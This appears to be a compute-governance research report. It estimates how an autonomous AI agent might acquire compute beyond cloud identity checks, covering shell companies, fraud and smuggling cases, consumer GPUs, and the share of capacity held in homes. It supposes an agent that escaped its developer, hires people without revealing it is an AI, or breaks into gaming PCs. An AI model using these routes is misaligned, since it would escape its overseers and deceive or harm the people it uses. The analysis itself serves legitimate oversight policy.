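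In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling and upheld the act. The Treasury could therefore bring back domestic reporting with a new rule, without asking Congress. FinCEN had said it would finalize the exemption in 2025, but the interim rule was still in force at the end of that year. New York's own ownership-reporting law for limited liability companies took effect in January 2026. It covers only companies formed abroad, because Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have applied it to those formed in the United States.

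Hao Global, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions would be exempt from federal reporting today, and Parks's two companies presumably would be too. The register probably wouldn't have stopped them anyway. FinCEN did not verify what companies reported, and the act let law enforcement, security agencies and banks consult the register, but not cloud companies or chip sellers. The owners were also real people who could have reported truthfully. The register would have been more useful to investigators, who could have looked up what other companies a suspect controlled.

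The exemption could help an agent more than it helps people like Parks. Under the original rule, an American shell company that complied had to send the government a human's identity document. Now its founder may only have to satisfy a formation firm, and in the field experiments, many American formation firms asked for no identification. But if the company wants a bank account, the bank still has to identify the people behind it.

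### What an agent would need people for

The chip buyers needed a lot of people to sign the certificates, arrange to collect boards from Lenovo's distribution center, rent the warehouses and move the labels. An agent can negotiate by email and sign electronically, but it can't move hardware. It would also need a building with enough electricity to run the servers. Hsu's order cost about $185,000 for each board of eight GPUs, the same as renting eight GPUs at $5 an hour each for a little over six months. Buying could therefore save money for an agent that planned to run for years, but only if it had people to install and maintain the machines.

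Ho and Parks needed much less help. They took no deliveries, and the published accounts don't mention them meeting anyone from the providers. Ho's scheme consisted of stolen details, false email accounts and persuasive messages, all of which an agent could in principle manage by itself. In AISI's tests, an agent invented online identities without being told to. But a stolen card is unlikely to pay for a server for long.

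A bank account in a company's name would last longer. According to SecurityWeek, Parks moved some of his proceeds into an account belonging to his company, CP3O LLC, and used the money to secure a $75,000 loan. An agent would need a person to open such an account, or a forgery good enough to deceive the bank. It could keep its money in cryptocurrency instead, but then it would have to find a provider that accepts cryptocurrency from unidentified customers.

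An AI agent could also hire someone to help it get past identity checks. The US Department of Justice reports the sentencing of two Americans who helped North Korean computer workers pose as US residents. The workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and got jobs at more than 100 companies. The case shows that people will help remote customers or employees appear local, though it didn't involve renting compute. An agent with money could offer the same kind of work without revealing that it was an AI.

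Investigators can also find the people who help. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that in the Thai case, border officers at Newark airport took one defendant's phone in February 2026 and found a group chat called "GPU Partnership". The charges followed the next month. Parks boasted in a YouTube video about a "really nice crypto script". Officers could find similar evidence on the phone of someone an agent hired. One of the helpers in the North Korean case received nine years in prison, and the threat of such a sentence could make it harder for an agent to recruit anyone who understood what they were doing.

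### The customers nobody caught

These cases are a biased sample because they include only people who got caught. Ho and Parks left enormous bills, and Megaspeed imported a suspicious number of chips. *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lim, 2025) reports charges against three men over what may have been chips bound for China, and Fortune (2025) reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. A customer with a false name who paid on time and harmed nobody would give a cloud company little reason to call the police. None of these cases involves such a customer, and they can't show how many there are.

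Fortune (2026) reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, but that the flow has continued. More than half of the total came from one penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, so the figure is weak evidence about GPU smuggling.

Most failed attempts are also missing from court records. A cloud company that rejects a stolen card at sign-up has no loss to report, and the refused Thai orders are public only because prosecutors later brought charges. Court records therefore can't show how often the checks work.

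Court cases also tend to become public long after the fraud. Prosecutors unsealed the US indictment of Ho about 20 months after his fraud ended, and Parks was not arrested until more than two and a half years after his ended. If an agent rented servers under a stolen name in 2026, the public might not hear about it until 2028 or later, even if the provider noticed immediately.

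## What consumer GPUs can run, and what limits their use

KYC rules don't cover a model that runs at home on a gaming card, so other limits have to constrain an AI agent. The most important are the size of the model the card can hold, how capable a model of that size can be, and the need for a person to install the card.

### A gaming card, an H100 and a Rubin GPU

The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is "the most powerful GeForce GPU ever made", according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*. The table compares it with the H100 and with Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-center GPU. Nvidia's headline speeds for the H100 assume "sparsity", a shortcut that works only if many of the model's parameters are zero. Nvidia notes that the speed is halved without it, and the table uses this lower "dense" figure.

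| | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 210 trillion | 990 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| Link between cards | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |
| Power | 575 W | Up to 700 W | About 2,500 W, including its share of the data center |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | About $23,000 | No public list price |

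Data-center GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that the RTX 5090 lacks. Gaming cards have to use PCI Express, the ordinary slot on a computer's motherboard. The power figure for Rubin GPUs comes from Nvidia's estimate that a 100-megawatt data center can run 40,000 of them.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* reported the launch price and estimated that other manufacturers would charge about $2,500 for their versions. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the H100, so the table uses the price per GPU in Alan Hao Hsu's order from Lenovo. At these prices, not counting the rest of the computer, the RTX 5090 provides 4.6 times as much memory per dollar as the H100, six times as much memory bandwidth and 2.4 times as many operations per second. It is therefore the cheaper way to run a model that fits in its memory.

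### Memory decides which models fit

A GPU can generate text quickly only if the model's parameters are in its own memory. Developers often publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, and users can round them to 4 bits to save space, which is called quantization. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters then needs

1.05 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 × 10⁹ bytes,

or 525 GB. Dividing by 32 GB gives 16.4, so the parameters alone fill 17 RTX 5090s. They would fit on seven H100s or two Rubin GPUs. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 GB and fits on one gaming card with about half the memory to spare. At 16 bits it would need 60 GB, which is two cards.

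Quantization somewhat reduces a model's accuracy. Nvidia claims that models in its own 4-bit format often score within about 1% of their 8-bit versions, though it has an interest in saying so. More extreme rounding reduces accuracy further.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates the largest model that fits on a card by adding 0.54 bytes per parameter (4-bit formats store a little extra information), 6.6 GiB of working memory for about 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 GiB for other software. This gives a limit of about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 and 27 billion for its predecessor, the RTX 4090. Epoch notes that some models now write 20,000 tokens in a single answer, which would take 15 GiB of working memory. By the same formula, the RTX 5090 could then hold only about 25 billion parameters.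 An agent that has to keep track of a long task therefore needs a smaller model, or one that stores its working memory more compactly.

### Bandwidth decides how fast they run

To produce each token, the GPU reads every parameter that the model uses for it. The 30-billion-parameter model occupies 15 GB, so if it uses all its parameters each time, an RTX 5090 can produce at most

1,792 GB/s ÷ 15 GB ≈ 119 tokens per second.

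The processor could calculate 3,500 tokens per second if the parameters arrived fast enough, since each token takes about 60 billion operations and the card can perform 210 trillion per second. Data centers use the spare capacity by answering many customers at once, because the GPU can read a parameter once and apply it to all their requests. An agent working alone can do this only by running several copies of itself at once. Without those copies, it would run less than twice as fast on an H100, although the H100 can perform nearly five times as many operations per second.

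At 119 tokens per second, the gaming card would produce about ten million tokens a day, the total assumed earlier for a busy agent. Real speeds are lower than this limit, but much of an agent's total is text it reads, and a GPU can process many of those tokens at once. A single card running a small model could plausibly handle that workload.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster but saves no GPU memory, because the next token may use different parameters. The design suits data centers better than homes, where memory is a tighter limit than speed.

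The slow link between gaming cards matters less for running a model than it might appear from the table. If each of the 17 cards holds a few of the model's layers, each card passes only a few kilobytes to the next for each token. The cards take turns, so together they are no faster than one card with a very large memory. For a model that uses 32 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters at a time, the limit would be about 110 tokens per second. The lack of NVLink hinders training much more.

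An owner with only one card can keep most of a large model in ordinary computer memory, as Zheng and colleagues do. If the card had to fetch all 16 GB of active parameters through its slot for every token, at 64 GB/s in one direction, it would produce four tokens per second, though careful software can improve on this. An agent running at four tokens per second would still work, but an hour-long task could take it more than a day.

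### How far behind the frontier

Epoch's researchers compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. They drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average distance between the lines. In August 2025 the lag was 6 to 12 months, depending on the test:

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
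| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The longest lag in the table is the one based on users' judgments, which fits this explanation. But small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

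This is still Epoch's newest figure for consumer GPUs. Epoch AI's index of its work on open-weight models, *Open-weight models*, listed no update by late November 2026. Its newer estimates cover open-weight models of any size, which trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber skills as of October. The leading open-weight model in the cyber comparison, GLM-5.3, belongs to a family of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for one gaming card.

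*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, scored 11.8 to 13.2 percentage points below the best closed models. A related model with 235 billion parameters made up more than half of that gap on MMLU-Pro but almost none of it on NaturalReasoning. The larger model needs more GPUs, so adding GPUs would have helped with some tasks much more than others.

The gap between one gaming card and a full server may have narrowed since then. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models on an RTX 5090 gaming card, a workstation card with 96 GB and a server with eight H100s. It estimated that, with room for longer answers, the best configurations could score 78 to 84 on the gaming card, 85 to 88 on the workstation card and 86 to 90 on the server. These are upper bounds, but they may understate what the gaming card can do, because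 most of the models on it ran at 16 bits. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the best models on the workstation card, has 35 billion parameters and would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits by Epoch's formula.

An agent running a model a year behind the best still has considerable skills. The best models passed 60% on AISI's simplified self-replication tasks by summer 2025. If the lag Epoch found applied to those tasks, a model on a single gaming card would have reached the same level by summer 2026. That assumption is very uncertain, since Epoch mostly measured short answers to questions, and self-replication takes many steps in a row. Small models may well be further behind on long tasks, partly because they have less working memory.

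Leading closed models are probably much too large for one graphics card, so an agent that escaped from a leading developer couldn't copy itself to someone's gaming computer and run there. It could leave a smaller open-weight model there with instructions, but that model would be weaker and might not pursue the same aims. An agent confined to a single card is therefore more likely to be a small model that a person started, at least until small models improve.

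The models that consumer hardware can run are improving quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. In May 2024, the best model scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. In May 2026, the best was Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46 and is small enough for a gaming card. The limit on model size delays dangerous capabilities from reaching hardware that people already own, but it doesn't prevent this permanently.

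### Barriers at the shop and in the home

When new cards are scarce, shops often sell only one to each customer. After the RTX 5090 sold out, Nvidia let some American customers apply to buy one directly, but only if they had opened an Nvidia account by the card's release date. Like cloud companies' limits on new accounts, this rule used account history to keep out bulk buyers. Such limits are meant to hinder resellers, and shops drop them when supply recovers. They would slow someone buying 17 cards much more than someone buying one.

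An agent can order a card online, but a person has to receive the parcel and install it. Nvidia warns that installation takes some knowledge of computer parts. The card is 30 centimeters long, takes up three slots including clearance, and needs a power supply of at least 850 watts. A ready-built computer removes most of this work, but a person still has to unpack it, connect it and give the agent access. Seventeen cards would need several computers and someone willing to maintain them. Investigators could trace that person, as they traced people in the chip-smuggling cases.

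Instead of buying compute, an agent could break into someone's gaming computer, as criminals have done for years to mine cryptocurrency. The barriers are the computer's security and the risk that the owner notices games running slowly.

Electricity is a minor obstacle for one card. An RTX 5090 running at full power for 30 days uses 414 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $70 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting a data-center GPU for the same period at $5 an hour would cost $3,600. Seventeen cards at full power would draw nearly 10 kilowatts, more than five times what an ordinary American household circuit can supply. They would give off as much heat as six or seven electric heaters. In practice, the cards would take turns working and draw less. Heavy power use and heat can attract attention. In 2021, British police raided a building near Birmingham that they suspected was a cannabis farm,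 partly because of its heat. They found about 100 machines mining bitcoin on stolen electricity.

### Nvidia's license and the export rules

Since late 2017, the license for Nvidia's GeForce software has prohibited use in data centers, with an exception for cryptocurrency. Gaming cards need this software to work. The license does not define a data center. Nvidia said at the time that it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards at a smaller scale.

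The restriction keeps large cloud companies from using cheap gaming cards in their data centers, so their customers rent data-center GPUs instead. Smaller companies and marketplaces openly rent out RTX 4090s and 5090s, which suggests that Nvidia seldom enforces the term against them. The restriction doesn't apply to a card in a private home. The risk of a lawsuit over a software license would hardly deter an agent, although it might deter a business that hosted one.

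Export controls cover only the fastest gaming cards. Under the rules BIS adopted in October 2023, a chip that is not designed or marketed for data centers comes under the control on advanced AI chips if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's specifications give the following ratings, calculated in the same way as for the H100:

| Card | 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | Rating | Above 4,800? |
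|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,704 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 5,285 | Yes |
| RTX 5080 | 450.2 | 3,602 | No |
| RTX 3090 | 284.7 | 2,278 | No |

The RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, as much as the RTX 4090, and by Epoch's formula it can hold the same 27-billion-parameter model. The export limit is based on processing speed, but an agent running on one card mainly needs memory and bandwidth. Nvidia has responded to the limit by selling slower versions of its top cards in China, and workshops there have refitted RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory for AI work. The limit does not affect buyers in the United States or most of Europe.

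Used cards are even easier to obtain without leaving a record, because private sellers do not have to ask who the buyer is. Miners sold large numbers of these cards when Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces since June 2023 to verify businesses that sell large volumes of new goods, but it does not require marketplaces to identify buyers.

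### Should shops record bulk sales?

Most proposals for governing compute exempt gaming cards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends excluding small-scale computing from controls, largely to protect privacy and ordinary uses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. If that means the equivalent of eight H100s, measured by operations per second, a person could own 37 RTX 5090s without monitoring. Those cards would have 1,184 GB of memory, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter model. A limit based on memory would allow only 20 cards, still enough for one copy. The proposal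 is aimed at people who build new models and would do little to restrict those who run existing ones.

A milder rule would require shops to record the identity of anyone who buys many GPUs. American businesses already have to report customers who pay more than $10,000 in cash, a threshold that six RTX 5090s would exceed at their launch price. Extending this rule to card payments, with a threshold of, say, eight top-end GPUs a month, would affect few gamers, since hardly any need more than one. It would mostly affect computer builders, universities, animation studios and resellers, many of which already have business accounts. The cost would be modest, and investigators would have a record if someone assembled a machine for a very large model.

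A limit on bulk purchases cannot apply to someone who buys a single card, and one card is enough to run a 30-billion-parameter model. Covering that buyer would require shops to identify everyone who buys a capable graphics card. Shops sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, nearly all for games and ordinary work. Even a rule that covered only the most powerful tenth would create millions of records a year to find a handful of suspicious buyers, if there were any. The rule would also have to include laptops with large memories, which can run the same models without a separate card.

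The United States has tried something similar with cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. Since 2006, buyers have had to show identification and stay within daily and monthly limits. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the number of methamphetamine labs found by police fell at first and then rose again, partly because people worked in groups, with each person buying a legal amount. It also found that electronic records helped shops enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of labs.

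Graphics cards would probably be harder to control this way. A drug maker has to keep buying ingredients, so sales records may reveal a pattern, but a graphics card works for years after one purchase and can change owners several times. Recording bulk sales might be worthwhile as an inexpensive way to help investigate large buyers. Checking every buyer would be far more expensive and intrude more on privacy, and it would still leave the cards already in people's homes unrecorded.

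## How much inference compute is consumer hardware

In mid-2026, gaming cards held roughly a quarter of the world's computing capacity for AI, measured by the operations they could perform at full speed. Most of these cards have too little memory to run a capable agent, and the ones with enough held about 4% of the world's capacity. Their owners mostly play games on them, so the cards probably perform well under 1% of all inference. These are rough estimates, because nobody counts the cards in use or records what people run on them.

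### Four meanings of "share"

The share of inference compute in consumer hardware could mean four things. Its share of all installed capacity is an upper limit, which consumer hardware would reach only if every gamer switched to running AI. Its share of capacity with enough memory for useful models matters to an agent looking for somewhere to run. Its share of the inference that people actually run shows how much AI use already happens where providers can't see it. Its share of the hardware that someone could buy or rent within a year matters most to a buyer who starts without any hardware.

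All four come from one formula:

consumer share = (N × p × f for consumer hardware) ÷ (N × p × f for all hardware)

N is the number of units, p is the capacity of each unit in H100-equivalents (one Nvidia H100 is 1), and f is the fraction of that capacity used for inference. In the capacity estimates, f is 1 because a card running a game could run a model instead.

### The data-center side

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the most detailed public count of data-center AI chips. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed in dense 8-bit operations. It leaves out gaming GPUs, so it can be added to a count of graphics cards without overlap.

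The quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents sold from the start of 2022 to June 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total 8-bit capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives

12.6 million × 2.6 ≈ 33 million

by mid-2026. Other figures fit this path. Epoch AI put total sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies that 4.5 million of those were sold in the last quarter alone. The stock has grown since June. Google's chips added another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

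Most of Epoch's estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this hardly matters because so many are new. The delay between delivery and use matters more. Assuming a delay of one quarter, Epoch estimated that 16 million of the 20 million were in operation at the end of 2025. With the same delay, about 27 million of the 33 million would be running in mid-2026.

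### The graphics cards

Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards for desktop computers in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* by the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research. Adding earlier figures relayed by TechPowerUp and I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives totals of about 35 million cards in 2024, 44 million in 2025 and 24 million in the first half of 2026.

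That is just over 100 million cards in two and a half years, a reasonable low estimate of the number in use. Many people keep a card for longer, so the middle estimate is four years of sales, about 150 million, and the high estimate is five years, about 200 million. Peddie also forecasts the number of cards in use, but his forecasts have changed a lot. In late 2024 he expected 119 million by 2028. A year later, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) forecast 152 million by 2029, and his latest forecast is 193 million by 2030.

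We can estimate how powerful the average card is from the monthly hardware survey of users of Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. In 2025 the most common cards were mainstream models such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, each found in roughly 5% of computers. About 1% had an RTX 4090.

The survey is voluntary and covers only Steam users. Its results can jump from month to month as the mix of countries changes, and it misses machines bought for AI and never used for games, which probably have better cards than average. It also includes laptops and computers without a separate graphics card, neither of which Peddie counts. The table therefore uses a rounded mix of cards guided by the survey. The ratings are for Nvidia cards, which made up 92% of sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot.

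| Type of card | Examples | Assumed share of cards | H100-equivalents per card | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or basic | GTX 1650 | 25% | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Mainstream | RTX 3060, 4060 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Upper middle | RTX 4070, 5070 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| Top-end, 16 GB | RTX 5080 | 2% | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| Top-end, 24 GB or more | RTX 3090, 4090, 5090 | 3% | 0.30 | 0.009 |

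The contributions add up to 0.07, so about 14 average gaming cards match one H100 in 8-bit operations. The result depends mostly on the assumption about mainstream cards, which is fairly safe. The 3% in the last row is less certain but matters more for agents.

### Low, middle and high estimates

For all installed capacity, the calculation is:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in use | 100 million | 150 million | 200 million |
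| H100-equivalents per card | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Capacity of gaming cards | 5 million | 10.5 million | 20 million |
| Data-center capacity | 33 million | 33 million | 27 million |
| Consumer share | 13% | 24% | 43% |

The high case counts only data-center chips already in operation. None of the cases includes laptops with dedicated graphics chips. If there were 100 million of those at 0.05 H100-equivalents each, the middle estimate would rise from 24% to 32%.

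A 24 GB card can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters, which is a sensible minimum for a capable agent. The three cases assume that 2%, 3% or 5% of cards have at least 24 GB of memory. All data-center chips count in full, because most have enough memory and the rest have fast links to one another.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with at least 24 GB | 2 million | 4.5 million | 10 million |
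| H100-equivalents per card | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Capacity of these cards | 0.5 million | 1.35 million | 3.5 million |
| Data-center capacity | 33 million | 33 million | 27 million |
| Consumer share | 1.5% | 4% | 11% |

Lowering the minimum to 16 GB would add the RTX 5080 and several cheaper cards and raise the share by a few percentage points, but those cards can only hold smaller models.

Estimating how much inference people actually run at home is much harder, because f is then a guess about behavior. The middle case assumes that 5% of card owners run models for 10% of the day (2.4 hours), which makes f equal to 0.5%. The low case assumes that 1% of owners run them for about 14 minutes a day, and the high case assumes that 10% do so for nearly five hours.

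Estimates of f for data centers also vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) relays a forecast that inference will take 34% of AI infrastructure spending in 2026, though its share of spending may differ from its share of compute. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts inference at about two-thirds of AI compute.

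| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of gaming cards | 5 million | 10.5 million | 20 million |
| Fraction used for inference | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Data-center capacity | 33 million | 33 million | 27 million |
| Fraction used for inference | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| Consumer share | 0.002% | 0.3% | 4% |

Consumer hardware probably produces an even smaller share of the text, because data centers process many customers' requests at once and so produce more text with the same capacity. Even in the high case, nearly all inference runs on company-owned hardware.

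Peddie's figures give about 47 million new consumer cards for the 12 months to June 2026. These are better than the cards already in use, so 0.10 H100-equivalents per card is a reasonable average. That makes 4.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million in new data-center chips, so consumer cards are 19% of the year's new compute. Averages of 0.08 and 0.14 would give 16% and 25%.

The RTX 5090 is the only gaming card in Nvidia's current range with at least 24 GB. If it made up 3% of the year's card sales, people bought 1.4 million of them, or about 3% of the year's new capacity. Peddie's sales figures make a 3% share plausible. He valued the 12 million cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, an average of $733 each. At $2,500 each, 3% of those cards would account for about a tenth of that revenue.

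An agent needs only a tiny part of the year's output of either consumer or datacenter chips. Buying the whole output would mean competing with gamers for the consumer chips and with the largest technology companies for the datacenter chips.

### How the yardstick changes the answer

Measures other than 8-bit operations give quite different results. An RTX 5090 performs 0.21 times as many dense 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but has 0.53 times its memory bandwidth. Both ratios are calculated from the chips' data sheets, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the same bandwidth for the H100. The last two columns apply these two measures to the middle case of 150 million cards.

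| Yardstick | RTX 5090 compared with an H100 | Average gaming card | Share of all installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations | 210 ÷ 990 = 0.21 | 0.035 | 14% |
| Dense 8-bit operations | 838 ÷ 1,979 = 0.42 | 0.07 | 24% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 ÷ 3.35 = 0.53 | 0.11 | 33% |

The 16-bit figure is half the 8-bit one because Nvidia halves the speed of its gaming cards, but not the H100, for 16-bit work that adds up results at full precision. The data-center total hardly changes between the rows. For example, a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit operations and 2.4 in bandwidth.

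Bandwidth is the best of the three measures for an agent working alone on one card, and operations are better for a company with thousands of customers. The choice of measure makes less absolute difference for cards with at least 24 GB, whose share ranges from 2% by 16-bit operations to 5% by bandwidth.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li also develops an index meant to measure inference directly, comparing chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of the results, the index estimates how many requests a chip could handle at once if each had 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. By this measure, a GB300 equals eight H200s, and data-center capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

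Consumer hardware would do very badly on this test. By Epoch's rule of thumb for gaming cards, 262,000 tokens of context would need about 216 GiB of working memory, which would take seven RTX 5090s before loading the model. Newer models store context more compactly, but a task of this length still suits a data center far better than a home. The index is also only a rough guide, because a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 achieved only about half of the predicted output.

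So consumer hardware's share is highest for short tasks on small models and close to zero for long tasks on large ones. An agent that wanted to use home computers would have to divide its work accordingly.

### A check against Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's accounts are a check independent of Peddie's shipments and Steam's users. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion, $89.0 billion of it from data centers. The remaining $7.2 billion included workstations and cars as well as gaming, so gaming made up at most 7.5% of revenue.

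This looks much smaller than the 19% estimated for a year's sales. But a dollar spent on a gaming card buys more operations. An RTX 5090 costs $1,999 at its launch price and provides 0.42 H100-equivalents, which is about $4,800 for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI prices a B300 at $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Gaming cards are therefore about 3.6 times cheaper for the same capacity, and adjusting for this gives

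(7.2 × 3.6) ÷ (7.2 × 3.6 + 89.0) ≈ 23%.

The two methods' results are closer than such rough inputs justify. Some of the $7.2 billion is unrelated to gaming, which pushes the 23% estimate up. Two other factors push it down. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to companies that build the finished cards, so it receives less than the shop price, and its data-center revenue includes networking equipment that performs no AI operations. The 19% estimate also counts chips from Google and other designers, which don't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

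Revenue also understates consumer capacity because it covers only new sales. A graphics card bought in 2022 still works in 2026 but adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue that year, even if it is resold. Gaming was a much larger part of Nvidia's business when those cards were new.

### Apple computers, phones and marketplaces

The graphics processor in Apple's computers shares the computer's main memory, so an Apple laptop with 64 GB can hold a larger model than an RTX 5090 can, though it runs models more slowly. The most expensive Mac Studio of 2025 came with 512 GB, just short of the 525 GB that a model with 1.05 trillion parameters needs at 4 bits per parameter. The Mac Studio's memory bandwidth is 819 GB/s, about a quarter of an H100's.

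Apple doesn't publish how many Macs it sells. If 100 million Macs with Apple's own chips are in use, and they average 0.03 H100s by bandwidth, they add up to 3 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 16 million for graphics cards. If a tenth of them have at least 32 GB of memory and average 0.08 H100s, those 10 million Macs would add 0.8 million H100-equivalents and raise the large-memory share by bandwidth from about 5% to 7%. The number of Macs with that much memory is a guess, but the true number would have to be several times higher to push the share much above 7%.

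Including phones would make the total misleading. A billion recent phones with 50 GB/s of bandwidth each would amount to 15 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all the graphics cards, but most have 8 to 12 GB of memory, which limits them to very small models. They also overheat and drain their batteries under constant load, and their operating systems stop programs that run for long in the background. An estimate of where a capable agent could run should therefore exclude phones, though they are relevant to estimating who can use a chatbot offline.

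Peer-to-peer marketplaces rent out some of the cards already counted above, so they add nothing to the total. Their own figures suggest that they rent out little compute. Salad, which rents out idle gaming computers, has advertised about 60,000 GPUs active each day. If all were RTX 4090s, they would equal 20,000 H100s, or 0.06% of data-center capacity. Aethir claims nearly 440,000 GPU "containers." Even if each held a whole H100, which is unlikely, they would equal 1.3% of that capacity.

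Marketplaces have an incentive to look large, and some pay owners in their own cryptocurrency for connecting hardware, which also rewards people for registering fake machines. The number of GPUs connected to the marketplace io.net reportedly fell from about 600,000 to 10,000 in April 2024, after it began testing for fakes. A regulator that wanted to know how much capacity marketplaces offer would have to measure it independently.

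### The share since 2023

Gaming cards used to make up most of the world's AI-capable hardware. The table is based on the assumptions that the number of cards stayed at 150 million and that the average card improved steadily from 0.045 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 0.07 in mid-2026, as people replaced old cards.

| Date | Data-center chips (H100-equivalents) | Gaming cards (H100-equivalents) | Share of gaming cards |
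|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 6.8 million | 81% |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | 8.3 million | 54% |
| Mid-2025 | 12.6 million | 9.0 million | 42% |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 9.8 million | 33% |
| Mid-2026 | 33 million | 10.5 million | 24% |

The first row is somewhat exaggerated, because Epoch's count leaves out chips sold before 2022 and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. But the direction is not in doubt, since data-center capacity grew about twentyfold in two and a half years, while the graphics card market had barely recovered from a slump. Card shipments in the second quarter of 2023 were 36% lower than a year earlier, according to TechPowerUp.

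Gaming cards' share will probably keep falling. Epoch AI finds that the capacity data centers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, they will add some 50 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2027, and gaming cards' share will drop to about 13%. Growth may slow before then, but it would have to slow a lot for gaming cards to catch up.

### How much cloud KYC could cover

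Data centers hold about 96% of the capacity with enough memory for a useful agent, but cloud KYC can't cover all of it, because many companies use their own chips. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of all those operating, and these developers mostly run on hardware that they or their parent companies own. Identity checks on cloud customers could cover at most about three-quarters of the large-memory total. The share is probably a good deal lower, because Google and Meta also need chips for search, advertising and recommendations.

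Much of the remaining compute belongs to few enough companies that customer checks are practical. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But if only these companies identified their customers, the other 29% would go unchecked. In mid-2026 that would be nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, about seven times the capacity of all gaming cards with at least 24 GB of memory. Some of this compute belongs to governments and companies that don't rent it out. Still, an agent turned away by the largest clouds would probably find more capacity at smaller providers than in people's homes, so extending checks to neoclouds and resellers would close a larger gap than regulating graphics cards.

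"Consumer" also describes the type of card, not where it is. Some of the cards in these estimates are for rent, and their providers could check customers' identities. Only the cards that people keep for their own use are entirely beyond such checks.

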